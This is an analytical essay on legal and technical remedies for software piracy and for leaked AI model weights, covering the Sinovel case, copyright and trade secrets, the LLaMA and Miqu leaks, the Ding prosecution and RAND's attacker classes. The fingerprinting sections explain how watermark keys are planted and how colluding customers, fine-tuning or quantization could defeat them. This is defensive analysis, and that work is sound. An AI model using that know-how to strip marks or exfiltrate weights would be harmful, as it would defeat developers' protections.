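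The case ended in 2012 with a confidential settlement, so outsiders can't tell who paid or how much. The computer makers were much better targets because they sold products and had assets in the United States. Bloomberg reported that hackers whom security researchers linked to China had access to CYBERsitter's computers for much of the lawsuit and disrupted the online sales the company depended on. Nobody proved that the Chinese government was responsible, but a small company that sues a government can face retaliation that BSA's targets could not have organized.

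### The bribed engineer

American Superconductor (AMSC), a Massachusetts company, made the electronics and software that control wind turbines. Most of its revenue came from one customer, Sinovel of Beijing, then China's largest turbine maker. A state-owned heavy machinery company had helped found Sinovel and still held a large stake, though well under half the shares. By March 2011 Sinovel had agreed to buy more than $800 million of AMSC's products and services.

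AMSC gave Sinovel only encrypted programs that ran on AMSC's own hardware, and kept the source code, the readable version that programmers edit, on restricted servers. Dejan Karabasevic, a Serbian engineer at AMSC's subsidiary in Klagenfurt, Austria, was one of the few people with access. Two Sinovel employees offered him a job contract worth about $1.7 million over several years. On March 7, 2011, he downloaded the code in Klagenfurt from a server in Wisconsin. He then adapted it so that Sinovel could run its turbines without buying from AMSC.

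That same month Sinovel began refusing AMSC's shipments and stopped paying for goods it had already received. AMSC's share price fell by more than 40 percent in a day when the company announced this in April. AMSC learned the reason in June, when its technicians in China examined a turbine that kept running after its software should have stopped it. They copied the software and found that it contained code AMSC had never released to Sinovel. Karabasevic's messages to Sinovel were still on his computers, and he confessed. In September 2011 an Austrian court sentenced him to three years, two suspended, and ordered him to pay AMSC €200,000.

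AMSC then sued in China for copyright infringement and theft of trade secrets, and opened an arbitration over the broken contracts. The claims totaled about $1.2 billion. AMSC had a confession, the messages and a copy of the stolen program, which is more evidence than most vendors ever have. But Sinovel argued that the lawsuits belonged in arbitration, and the courts spent years on that question. A court dismissed one copyright suit early on. Nearly seven years after the theft, AMSC had recovered nothing from Sinovel in China.

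### Why did Sinovel pay?

Like Li, the seller of cracked engineering software, Sinovel made the mistake of bringing the goods to American territory. In 2011 it put software built from the stolen code into turbines it had sold to customers in Massachusetts, one of them a short drive from AMSC. The FBI could collect the software from the turbines, and the American builders cooperated. Federal prosecutors in Wisconsin indicted Sinovel, its two employees and Karabasevic in June 2013.

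Sinovel first argued that prosecutors couldn't serve a summons on a Chinese company through its American subsidiary. An appeals court declined to intervene, and the case went to trial. In January 2018 a jury convicted Sinovel of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and wire fraud. The Justice Department said the theft had cost AMSC more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce.

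On July 3, three days before sentencing, Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million in two installments. The court fined Sinovel $1.5 million and put it on probation until it had paid. The judge had found that AMSC lost more than $550 million, so the settlement covered about a tenth of the loss. The two employees stayed in China and never stood trial.

Sinovel never explained publicly why it settled, but the timing suggests that the American conviction was the reason. It paid nothing while it faced only Chinese lawsuits, then settled less than six months after the verdict. Without a deal, the court could have ordered far more in restitution, and Sinovel would have had trouble doing business anywhere that American prosecutors had influence. Its overseas sales were probably another reason to settle. As part of the deal, AMSC licensed Sinovel to use its technology in one family of turbines, so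 Sinovel's customers no longer had machines running on stolen code.

Foreign sales can't be the whole explanation, though. Sinovel had been closing foreign subsidiaries since 2013, and by 2018 it was losing money and had little left to protect abroad. It also benefited at home, because AMSC agreed to drop its Chinese cases, which were slow but still a risk to a company short of cash. If Sinovel had sold only in China from the beginning, AMSC would have had no American turbines to examine and prosecutors would have had a much weaker case. Many of the foreign firms that copy software sell only in their home market.

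### Trade pressure instead of lawsuits

Vendors that couldn't sue foreign governments asked their own government to bargain for them. Since 1989 the US Trade Representative has published the Special 301 report, a yearly review of how well other countries protect intellectual property. The report puts the worst on a Priority Watch List. It can also name a country a Priority Foreign Country, which then faces an investigation that can end in tariffs.

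Unlike a lawsuit, tariffs can hurt companies that did not infringe. In early 1995 the United States announced tariffs on more than $1 billion of Chinese goods over piracy. The tariffs would have hurt Chinese exporters of products unrelated to the unlicensed software in Chinese offices, which gave Beijing a reason to act that no copyright suit could have given it. The two governments reached an agreement within weeks, and they reached another after the United States made a similar threat in 1996.

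China's promises about its own offices then came repeatedly:

| Promise | Who would use only licensed software | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Local governments, added to central and provincial ones | End of 2004 |
| 2005 | Government offices at every level | End of 2005 |
| 2010–2011 | Central, then provincial, then local offices, in stages | 2011 to 2013 |
| 2020 (trade agreement) | All government agencies and state-owned entities | Yearly audits by independent firms |

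Each new deadline suggests that officials had missed the one before. In the early 2010s the Trade Representative reported that American companies had seen only modest growth in software sales to the Chinese government. Those sales are a poor measure of compliance, since a ministry that replaces a pirated copy of Microsoft Office with a licensed Chinese program has kept the promise. BSA's estimate of the unlicensed share of software in China fell from 92 percent in 2003 to 66 percent in 2017, but it covers far more than government offices. China was still on the Priority Watch List in 2025.

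Ukraine is the clearest case of a government cited for its own use of unlicensed software. In 2013 the U.S. Trade Representative named it a Priority Foreign Country, partly because its agencies used unlicensed programs. In early 2014, as Russia moved into Crimea, the United States decided to take no action. Governments weigh trade pressure against everything else they want from another country, and software vendors don't decide which takes priority.

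Pressure to enforce copyright can also help a government suppress its critics. In the 2000s, Russian police raided advocacy groups and newspapers on the pretext of looking for pirated Microsoft software, and took their computers. In 2010, after The New York Times reported on the raids, Microsoft gave such groups a free blanket license so that the police would have no grounds for raiding them.

In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, its economy ministry proposed lifting liability for using unlicensed software from countries that had imposed sanctions. The proposal did not become law in that form, and neither did a later bill on compulsory licenses for foreign works. Russia adopted narrower measures. A government decree cut to zero the compensation owed to patent owners from "unfriendly" countries when their inventions were used with official permission, but it didn't cover software copyright.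 Another measure let importers bring in listed goods without the brand owner's consent. A presidential decree in May 2022 let Russian companies pay many foreign rights holders in rubles, into special accounts that the owners couldn't freely use. Russian firms still needed a license to use a Western program, even if the vendor had stopped selling licenses in Russia.

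## What could a developer do if a customer leaked its model weights?

Software vendors had a clear copyright in the programs that firms and governments copied, but a developer may have no copyright in its model weights. If a customer leaked the weights, the developer could sue for breach of contract, provided it could prove which customer was responsible. It would have much more trouble stopping strangers who had downloaded them.

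### Why customers hold weights

When people use an AI model over the internet, the weights stay on the developer's computers. Banks, hospitals and military agencies often can't send their data to an outside company, so some developers let customers run the model on their own premises. The French developer Mistral builds models that companies can run on a modest cluster of their own, which also lowers running costs, according to Contrary Research's *Mistral AI*, a profile written for investors. Since 2025 Google has offered its Gemini models on Distributed Cloud, on-premises hardware that can run without an internet connection. Cohere, a Canadian developer, also installs models in customers' data centers.

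A leak matters only when the developer has tried to limit who gets the weights, and many models are free to copy. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 61.4 percent of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had permissive licenses, which let anyone pass the weights on.

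Developers and their on-premises customers usually negotiate contracts in private, so the licenses for published models are the closest public guide to their terms. Meta's license for Llama 3 allows copying and redistribution, has no audit clause, and requires users to delete the weights if Meta ends the license over a breach. Mistral's 2024 research license also requires users to delete every copy when their license ends. A private contract would normally add a ban on disclosure, and could add an audit clause like Oracle's.

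Audits and deletion clauses would do little about a leak. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so an employee could copy it to a cheap portable drive without changing the number of installations an auditor would count. A customer could also secretly keep a backup and still send the developer a certificate of deletion.

Suppose a developer installs its model at 40 companies, each paying $500,000 a year. An employee at one of the companies, a bank, posts the weights online. A consulting firm downloads them and sells a service that runs on the model. The developer wants compensation from the bank and a court order against the consulting firm.

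### Is there a copyright in weights?

Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights, partly because no person writes them. The U.S. Copyright Office won't register material if a machine, rather than a person, determined its form. It compares someone who types a prompt into an AI model to someone who gives instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison also fits training, because engineers choose the data and methods but an automatic process sets the billions of individual weights.

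They also argue that weights are functional. The Copyright Act does not protect any procedure, process, system or method of operation, and weights amount to a procedure for turning an input into an output.

Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though it is functional and people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from weights because object code is a translation of a program that people wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. This distinction supports the argument that weights lack a human author better than the argument that they are too functional to protect, since object code also exists to make a machine do something.

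A developer could try to claim copyright in its training data as a creative compilation. But US law has no separate right in databases, and collecting whatever is available on the web involves little creative selection. The claim would be stronger for a small, hand-picked dataset, though the developer would still have to show that the weights reproduce the selection.

Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, come closest to a contrary view, treating training as compression. By their count, a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model learned from more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), each needing at least 17 bits. That is roughly 32 terabytes of text, while the weights take up 140 gigabytes. To show that some of the text stays in the weights, they gave the model the opening of Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green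 ideas sleep furiously," which a model that had learned only what makes sense would not predict. After "Colorless," the model assigned "green" a probability of 0.2, against 0.003 for "red" or "blue," and it gave each later word more than 0.9.

If weights are a copy of the training data or a work derived from it, copyright law applies to them. But the copyright in the training data mostly belongs to the people who wrote it, so this doesn't help the developer much. Franceschelli and colleagues leave open whether choosing data and settings makes the developer an author. They suggest that the European Union's database right, which protects investment rather than creativity, might cover weights as a collection of numbers.

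The EU's database right may not protect model weights. It covers collections of independent items, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that the protected investment must go into obtaining existing data, not creating new data, and training creates the weights. The right belongs only to makers based in the EU, so Mistral might be able to claim it but an American developer could not.

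Chae and colleagues reported in 2026 that there was still no settled precedent on whether copyright protects model weights. The closest ruling came from the Beijing Intellectual Property Court on March 31, 2025. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, sued the company behind the B612 camera app over a model that transforms pictures. The court protected Douyin's model under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law but not under copyright law, according to The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) describes the decision as the first in China to hold that the law protects a model's structure and parameters as competitive interests.

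The ruling might help a developer sue a competitor in China. A similar ruling would be hard to get in the United States, because federal copyright law overrides most state claims that are really about copying, including unfair competition claims.

Courts in Munich and London have also ruled on whether weights contain other people's works. In a case about song lyrics, the Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorized them and that the weights therefore reproduced them. London's High Court held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs (The Decoder, *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*). Getty's case was on appeal in February 2026 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *World Map Copyright Cases*, 2026). Under the Munich ruling, a songwriter might be able to sue the consulting firm in the example even if the developer couldn't.

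Even a clear copyright might not bring the developer much money. A model would probably count as one work, which would limit statutory damages to $150,000, though the developer could try to prove a larger actual loss. A copyright would be more useful for limiting the spread of the weights, because it binds people who never signed a contract and lets the developer send takedown notices to websites that host the file.

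### Trade secrets

Trade secret law can protect model weights even if they have no human author. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the developer would have to show that the weights were valuable because competitors didn't have them, and that it had taken reasonable measures to keep them secret. Giving the weights to 40 customers doesn't end this protection if each customer promises confidentiality. The developer would have a stronger case if it had also encrypted the files, limited which employees could access them, and kept a record of every copy.

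The developer would have a strong case against the bank employee, since he disclosed something he knew he had to keep secret. A court could award the developer its losses and the employee's gains, plus up to twice that amount if he acted willfully. But the employee probably couldn't pay for a model that cost $50 million to train.

The consulting firm is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the weights improperly. News reports about the leak would help prove that, but the publicity also weakens the claim, because information that everyone can get is no longer secret. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an injunction against a man who had posted code for decrypting DVDs, partly because so many others had already published it. The developer would have to act before copies spread, possibly within a few hours.

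### What the bank signed

The bank promised not to disclose the weights, so the developer has a contract claim against it, but not against the consulting firm, which promised nothing. Henderson and Lemley point out that intellectual property rights can be enforced against anyone, while contracts can't. People who repost a model often change its license terms or leave them out, so a later user may never see them.

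Copyright law might also override the contract. Several US appeals courts have held that a state-law claim fails if the right it enforces is equivalent to copyright, even when the material has no copyright protection. Genius, a lyrics website whose terms forbade copying, sued Google for breach of contract, and in 2022 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, rejected the claim. Other courts follow a 1996 ruling that copyright law rarely overrides an agreement between two parties.

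The bank's contract would probably survive in either group of courts. In 2024 a California judge dismissed claims that the social network X based on its terms of service, but he distinguished those terms from an "arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties." Courts also tend to enforce promises to pay. Henderson and Lemley are skeptical mainly of terms that a company imposes on the public, such as a ban on using a chatbot's answers to train a competitor.

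The amount the bank would owe depends on the contract. Business software contracts often cap each side's liability at about a year's fees. The developer could then recover at most $500,000 for the loss of a $50 million model, unless the contract made an exception for breaches of confidentiality. The developer could also ask the bank to agree in advance to pay a fixed sum if it leaked the weights. Courts usually enforce such an agreement if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a punishment.

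### Does it matter if someone broke a lock?

A developer might encrypt the weights so that they work only on the customer's machines. But section 1201, the law that Synopsys used against Ubiquiti, protects only copyrighted works. If weights have no copyright, removing encryption that protects only the weights probably doesn't violate it.

The developer could base a claim on the software that runs the model rather than on the weights. That software is probably copyrightable, so an employee who decrypted a package containing both might be liable for gaining access to the software. But the software is simple and easy to replace, and a court might not accept that encryption on the weights was really meant to protect it.

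Henderson and Lemley also consider whether a developer could make its model memorize text the developer owns and then claim that the model contains a copyrighted work. They think developers are unlikely to try this in court because authors who sue developers over training data make the same argument.

The federal computer hacking law would add little. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that people don't violate it by misusing information they have permission to access, so an administrator at the bank whose job was to install the weights probably wouldn't violate it by leaking them.

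### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta has never publicly identified the leaker.

Meta responded with copyright takedown notices to sites hosting the files, including one in March 2023 to the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Henderson and Lemley, it gave up as copies multiplied and the people who had posted them began to contest the notices. A takedown notice costs little to send, but if the person who posted the file formally objects, the host can normally restore it unless the sender sues. Meta would then have had to ask a judge to rule on whether copyright protects weights, and it risked a precedent that would weaken its claim to every model it made.

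Meta is not known to have sued anyone over the leak. To bring a contract claim against the researcher, it would have had to know who the researcher was. A trade secret claim against later users would have been weak within days, because anyone could download the files. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, under a license that let most businesses use it for free, so it had less reason to protect the old one. Henderson and Lemley wrote in late 2024 that no developer had yet sued to enforce its model's terms.

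### Miqu

In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face and gained attention through a link on 4chan. It matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, on most tasks in early user tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a watermarked version of an old model, in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leaked version was also quantized, meaning its weights had been rounded to fewer digits to make the file smaller. Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2 to quickly start working with a few customers.

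Mistral had better legal options than Meta. It knew which customer the leak came from, and a company is easier to sue than an anonymous researcher. A trade secret claim would have had a flaw, though, because Mensch also wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly." A defendant would have quoted that as an admission that Mistral hadn't taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Any copyright claim would also have been complicated, since the model started from Meta's weights.

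Mistral isn't known to have sued the customer, the employee or anyone who used the file. A comment on the leaked model's page, reportedly by Mensch, suggested only that the poster "might consider attribution." The replies, in Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution*, were mostly jokes, such as a proposed license called "apache-2.0-but-leaked." Several people asked for a full-precision version, which would be easier to modify.

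Mistral had reasons to respond with good humor that another developer might not have. The model was already old, the leak was good publicity, and suing an early customer could have scared off others. The case shows that a developer can learn where a leak came from, but it is poor evidence of what a court would have done.

### How a fingerprint works

The bank's contract helps the developer only if the developer knows that the bank's copy leaked. If all 40 customers received identical files, the developer can't tell from the file alone whose copy it is. A per-customer fingerprint makes each copy slightly different.

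Mensch didn't explain how Mistral's watermark worked. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the developer trains the model to answer certain prompts, called keys, with particular responses. To check a suspected copy, the developer enters the keys and counts how many responses match. It doesn't need the copy's weights, so it could test the consulting firm's service as an ordinary customer.

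A key made of random characters is easy to plant but also easy to spot, so a firm hiding a stolen model could refuse to answer such prompts. An ordinary English key is harder to spot, but if the response is a random word, learning the pair distorts the model. In tests, performance dropped significantly after the model learned 256 such pairs.

They solved this by picking responses that are sensible but unusual. For each key, they ranked the possible next words by probability, skipped the most likely ones, which together accounted for 80 percent of the probability, and picked one of the next three at random. For the key "On cold mornings I like a bowl of," the likely words might be "oatmeal" and "cereal," and the chosen response might be "soup."

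They then trained the model on these pairs, mixing in ordinary text generated by the original model so that it wouldn't forget other things. After every training step, they set each weight to three quarters of its original value plus one quarter of its new value. They put 24,576 pairs into a Llama model with 8 billion weights this way, without a significant drop in its general ability.

### The chance of a false accusation

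An innocent model might match some keys by luck. Because the developer chose each response at random from three words and kept the choice secret, another model should match any given key at most a third of the time. Nasery and colleagues use this to limit the chance of wrongly claiming an unrelated model:

*chance of a false claim ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)*

Here M is the number of keys tried, m is the number that match, and k is the number of words from which the developer chose each response. With 100 keys and three words, a model not derived from the developer's would match at most about 33 keys on average.

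| Matches out of 100 keys | Chance of a false claim is at most |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 2.4 |
| 50 | 1 in 260 |
| 60 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 70 | 1 in 480 billion |

The chance falls so quickly because the number of accidental matches rarely strays far from its average over many independent tries. Forty matches prove almost nothing, but 60 would be strong evidence even though 40 keys failed. Choosing from more words would make accidental matches rarer, but the researchers found that the model got noticeably worse once there were enough words to choose from.

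These odds concern whether a model is the developer's at all. The developer also has to avoid blaming the wrong customer.

### How many marks do 40 customers need?

In principle, a developer could use only six marks to tell which of 40 customers leaked a model, because six marks that are each either present or absent give 64 different patterns. But if the leaked model lost a single mark, its pattern might match another customer's. It is safer to give each customer 100 marks of its own, which takes 4,000 marks in all but puts only 100 in any one copy.

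If each customer's copy has a separate set of marks, two customers could compare their models' answers, find the prompts on which the models disagree, and refuse to answer those. Nasery and colleagues therefore assign each mark at random to a share of the customers, so that any small group will have some marks in common. To trace a copy, the developer tests every mark and, for each correct response, gives a point to every customer whose copy contained that mark. The customer with the most points is the likely source.

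One test used 2,048 marks and gave each copy about 24 percent of them, or about 498. If the bank's copy leaked, it would contain about 498 of the bank's marks but only about 121 of another customer's. Even if the leaked model lost 40 percent of its marks, it would still contain about 299 of the bank's and about 73 of the other customer's.

The number of marks needed rises with the logarithm of the number of customers, so for a 1 percent chance of failure, going from 100 customers to 10,000 requires about 50 percent more marks. It grows much faster with the number of customers who cooperate in a leak. In the researchers' proof, it rises in proportion to 2^K × K^(K+1), where K is the size of the group. This factor is 2 for one leaker, 32 for two and 648 for three.

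The researchers think large groups are unlikely because running several models for every query multiplies the cost. This is a reasonable argument about firms selling a service, but it is less reassuring about customers who want to publish the weights, since they might avoid that cost by combining their copies into one file.

### Do the marks survive?

People who download a model often fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), which can erase marks. Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned their marked models on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers. When they had planted 8,192 marks, more than 60 percent survived. When they had planted 1,024, 77 percent survived, compared with 9 percent for marks that used English keys with random responses.

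Making the marks more durable lowers the model's quality. Without the averaging and the mixed-in text, 97 percent of the 1,024 marks survived, but the model scored 58.0 instead of 61.1 on a set of general tests. A developer selling a model on its quality might not accept that drop.

The test was also mild, since the fine-tuning wasn't meant to remove the marks. Later in 2025, some of the same researchers tried ten published fingerprinting schemes against a firm deliberately hiding a stolen model. They got past all ten while keeping the models useful. The paper on collusion leaves combined attacks, such as fine-tuning by a group of customers, for later work. Marks are therefore much better evidence against a careless leaker than against an expert thief.

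Compression is another likely threat to these marks, since people commonly quantize large models to run them on cheaper hardware. Quantizing rounds every weight, which could change a response the model had only barely learned. Nasery and colleagues found that a model retained each mark less firmly as they planted more, so a heavily marked model may be more vulnerable to rounding. However, their main experiments tested fine-tuning, not compression. Miqu was quantized and Mensch said it was watermarked, but he didn't say whether anyone had recovered the mark from the leaked file.

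### What a fingerprint would prove in court

The bank could argue that the developer invented the evidence. Every model gives some response to every prompt, so a dishonest developer could record a leaked model's answers and claim to have planted them. To rule this out, the developer could deposit each customer's list of marks with an independent party before delivering the weights.

Proving a match also uses up the marks, because once the developer reveals its keys, anyone running a stolen copy can block them. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume that each key can be used in only one test. With 24,576 marks in a copy, the developer could run 245 tests of 100 keys each. If a model could hold only a few hundred marks, the developer could run only a few tests.

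Even a perfect match shows only that the leaked weights came from the bank's copy. An employee, a contractor or a hacker might have posted them. Synopsys had a similar problem when its data identified computers rather than the people using them. The developer could avoid this problem with a contract that made the bank responsible for any leak of its copy.

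## Who would be deterred from leaking or stealing weights?

License audits worked for software vendors partly because under-licensing goes on for years and payment can remedy it. Once Hertz had paid for its unlicensed copies, the vendors were about as well off as if it had bought them on time. Leaking model weights takes only one act of copying, and no payment can reverse it. If an employee of the bank in the last example posts the file online, strangers will have it within a day, and an auditor visiting the bank a month later would still count one installation.

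Vendors could also tolerate some copying, such as the 4 percent of Hertz's software that was unlicensed. If 4 percent of the developer's 40 customers, only one or two companies, leaked the weights, the developer would lose control of the model everywhere.

A legal threat can therefore help only if it deters people before they copy anything. In Becker's terms, the chance of getting caught times the resulting loss has to exceed the gain, and whether it does depends on who is tempted.

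### How careful will the customer be?

The bank gains nothing from a leak, so the question is how much it will spend to prevent one. Suppose a leak would cost the developer $50 million, and a fingerprint would always trace it to the bank. The bank has three choices:

- With no special precautions, the chance of a leak is 2 percent a year.
- Limiting who can read the file, and logging every access, costs $50,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.8 percent.
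- Adding sealed hardware, and a rule that two people must approve any copy, brings the cost to $200,000 a year and the chance down to 0.3 percent.

These numbers are invented, since nobody publishes leak rates. The table shows the cost of the precautions plus what the bank would pay the developer in an average year. The bank's cheapest choice is in bold.

| Most the bank could owe | No precautions | Limits and logs | Sealed hardware as well |
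|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 (a year's fees) | **$10,000** | $54,000 | $201,500 |
| $10 million | $200,000 | **$130,000** | $230,000 |
| $50 million | $1,000,000 | $450,000 | **$350,000** |

If the contract caps liability at a year's fees, the bank saves money by taking no precautions. The cap makes a rich bank behave like Shavell's judgment-proof defendants. A higher cap would lead customers to take more care, but the developer has 40 customers, and a leak from any one of them is enough to release the weights. If none of them took precautions, the chance of at least one leak would be 55 percent in a year and 91 percent over three years. Sealed hardware at all 40 would lower those chances to 11 and 30 percent.

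Few banks would accept $50 million of liability for a $500,000 service. The developer could instead write the precautions into the contract. Limits and logs at this bank would reduce the developer's average yearly loss from $1 million to $400,000, so it would gain even if it cut the bank's fee by the full $50,000. An audit clause would then be useful again. Before any leak, an auditor could check who can read the file and whether the logs are running, and the bank could turn a disabled log back on, just as a software customer can buy a missing license.

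The table leaves out the bank's reputation, its regulators and its wish to buy the next model, all of which would make it more careful. A start-up with few assets and no regulator has less to lose.

### The employee with access

An employee might post the weights for attention, for fun, or because he thinks models should be free. He probably owns too little for a damages award to deter him, but he could lose his job and his career, and possibly go to prison.

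How much an administrator at the bank fears punishment for leaking the weights depends on whether he expects to be caught. A fingerprint in the weights identifies only the bank. If 200 administrators can read the file and nobody logs access, any of them could be the leaker. If five can read it and the system records each copy, he is in serious danger of being caught. Limiting and logging access therefore makes the threat of punishment believable, provided the bank tells its staff about the fingerprint and these precautions.

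When a company pirated software, its having a large staff helped the vendor, because any employee who knew about the copying might report it. With model weights, each person who can read the file might also leak it, and a tip after the leak comes too late to stop it. Tips could still help earlier, for example if an administrator reported that his employer had switched off the logs.

Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison per count under federal law. But prosecutors have to show that the thief meant someone other than the owner to benefit economically and knew that the owner would be harmed. Someone who posts weights for free could dispute that they meant anyone to benefit economically. Mistral's CEO responded to the Miqu leak with a joke, so an employee who remembered it might also expect a mild response from the developer.

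### Linwei Ding and Google's secrets

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is the best-known insider convicted in the United States of stealing AI secrets. He took documents about chips and data center software rather than weights, and he took them from the developer rather than a customer. But like the bank's administrators, he copied files his employer had trusted him with.

Between May 2022 and May 2023, Linwei Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to the indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* During that period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that he promoted Zhisuan by circulating a document claiming experience with Google's computing platform and saying "we just need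 to replicate and upgrade it." Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as though he was at the office.

According to the indictment, Google questioned Ding about some uploads in December 2023, and he signed a statement that he had destroyed any confidential material he held. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer the same month. A developer would be unwise to rely heavily on a customer's certificate of deletion.

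In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) put his fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) put it at $25,000.

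Ding's sentence was above the standard range of zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property." Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Li, who sold cracked engineering software, got 12 years. The difference probably has a lot to do with price, because federal sentencing guidelines tie punishment for theft closely to the victim's loss. Prosecutors could add up the list prices of Li's programs, but Google's internal documents had no list price, and Google still had them after the theft.

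Weights have no list price either, but the sentencing guidelines let a judge count what it cost to develop a trade secret. If someone stole the $50 million model, prosecutors could ask for a much longer sentence than Ding's. Judging by Ding's case alone, an engineer who expected a founder's stake worth millions might consider a year in prison an acceptable risk.

The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor that the department said had given Zhisuan seed money; and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce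 ministry called the move "egregious."

The sanctions could matter more than the prison sentence. MiraclePlus has far more to lose than Ding had, because it has backed companies that are considering stock market listings in Hong Kong (The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*). If other investors fear the same treatment, an engineer with stolen files will find it harder to raise money. But sanctions deter investors only if they can tell in advance which deals would trigger them, and MiraclePlus says that it got no warning and denies having invested in Zhisuan.

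### RAND's ranking of attackers

Discussions of weight theft often sort attackers into five classes taken from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organization RAND. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues ranked attackers by operational capacity (OC), meaning roughly what they could bring to a single operation:

| Class | Attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
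| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies, ordinary operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | The top state agencies, highest priorities | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

RAND's 2024 report "Securing AI Model Weights" lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into hardware, and estimates which of five classes of attacker could carry out each one. It then describes five levels of security, each meant to hold off the corresponding class.

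The ranking sorts attackers by what they can do, not by how easily they can be deterred. It puts a bank employee and a crime syndicate in the same class because the employee's access makes up for a lack of skill, though the employee is much easier to deter. It also leaves out careless customers, the group a contract can influence most, because they aren't attackers.

RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five classes to the methods behind a model. It lists 44 ways to steal these methods, which it finds harder to contain than weights because someone can pass on an idea in a short conversation.

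### Criminals and their buyers

A criminal who broke into the bank's network would be about as hard to sue as a software pirate, and for the same reasons. Li could sell the same program hundreds of times because each buyer had a reason to keep quiet, but stolen weights lose their value as soon as one buyer publishes them. A thief would therefore do better to find one rich customer or demand a ransom from the developer.

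A rich buyer is easier to deter than a thief. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, provides for sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. According to *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, a note by the law firm King & Spalding, the first targets were brokers who bought and resold stolen technology, including the Russian business Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. The government also used the act against Ding's business network.

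Sanctions can shrink the market for stolen weights among companies that need American banks or customers, but they do nothing to deter ransom demands, because the victim pays the ransom.

### Foreign intelligence services

An intelligence service has little to fear from an American court. Immunity protects its government, and its officers can stay in their own country. Even state-owned companies with ordinary businesses have outlasted prosecutors. The Justice Department charged several companies of China's Pangang Group in 2012 over stolen methods for making a white pigment, and they spent years disputing whether prosecutors had properly served them a summons. The department dropped the case for good 15 years after the first indictment, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Walter Liew, the consultant accused of helping them, lived in California and was sentenced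 to 15 years in prison.

Sinovel paid for the code it stole, but only after putting the code into turbines in Massachusetts. If a service ran stolen weights in its own data center, investigators would have nothing to examine, and the developer could not test the service with fingerprint keys.

An intelligence service that can't break in from outside needs an insider, and insiders usually live where the police can arrest them. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. The charges are unproven, and an audio recorder can capture design ideas but not 140 gigabytes of weights.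 Still, arrests like his make recruiting insiders riskier. How much that helps depends on what the recruiter will pay, and Sinovel, a single company, offered AMSC's engineer about $1.7 million.

### Firms that would use leaked weights openly

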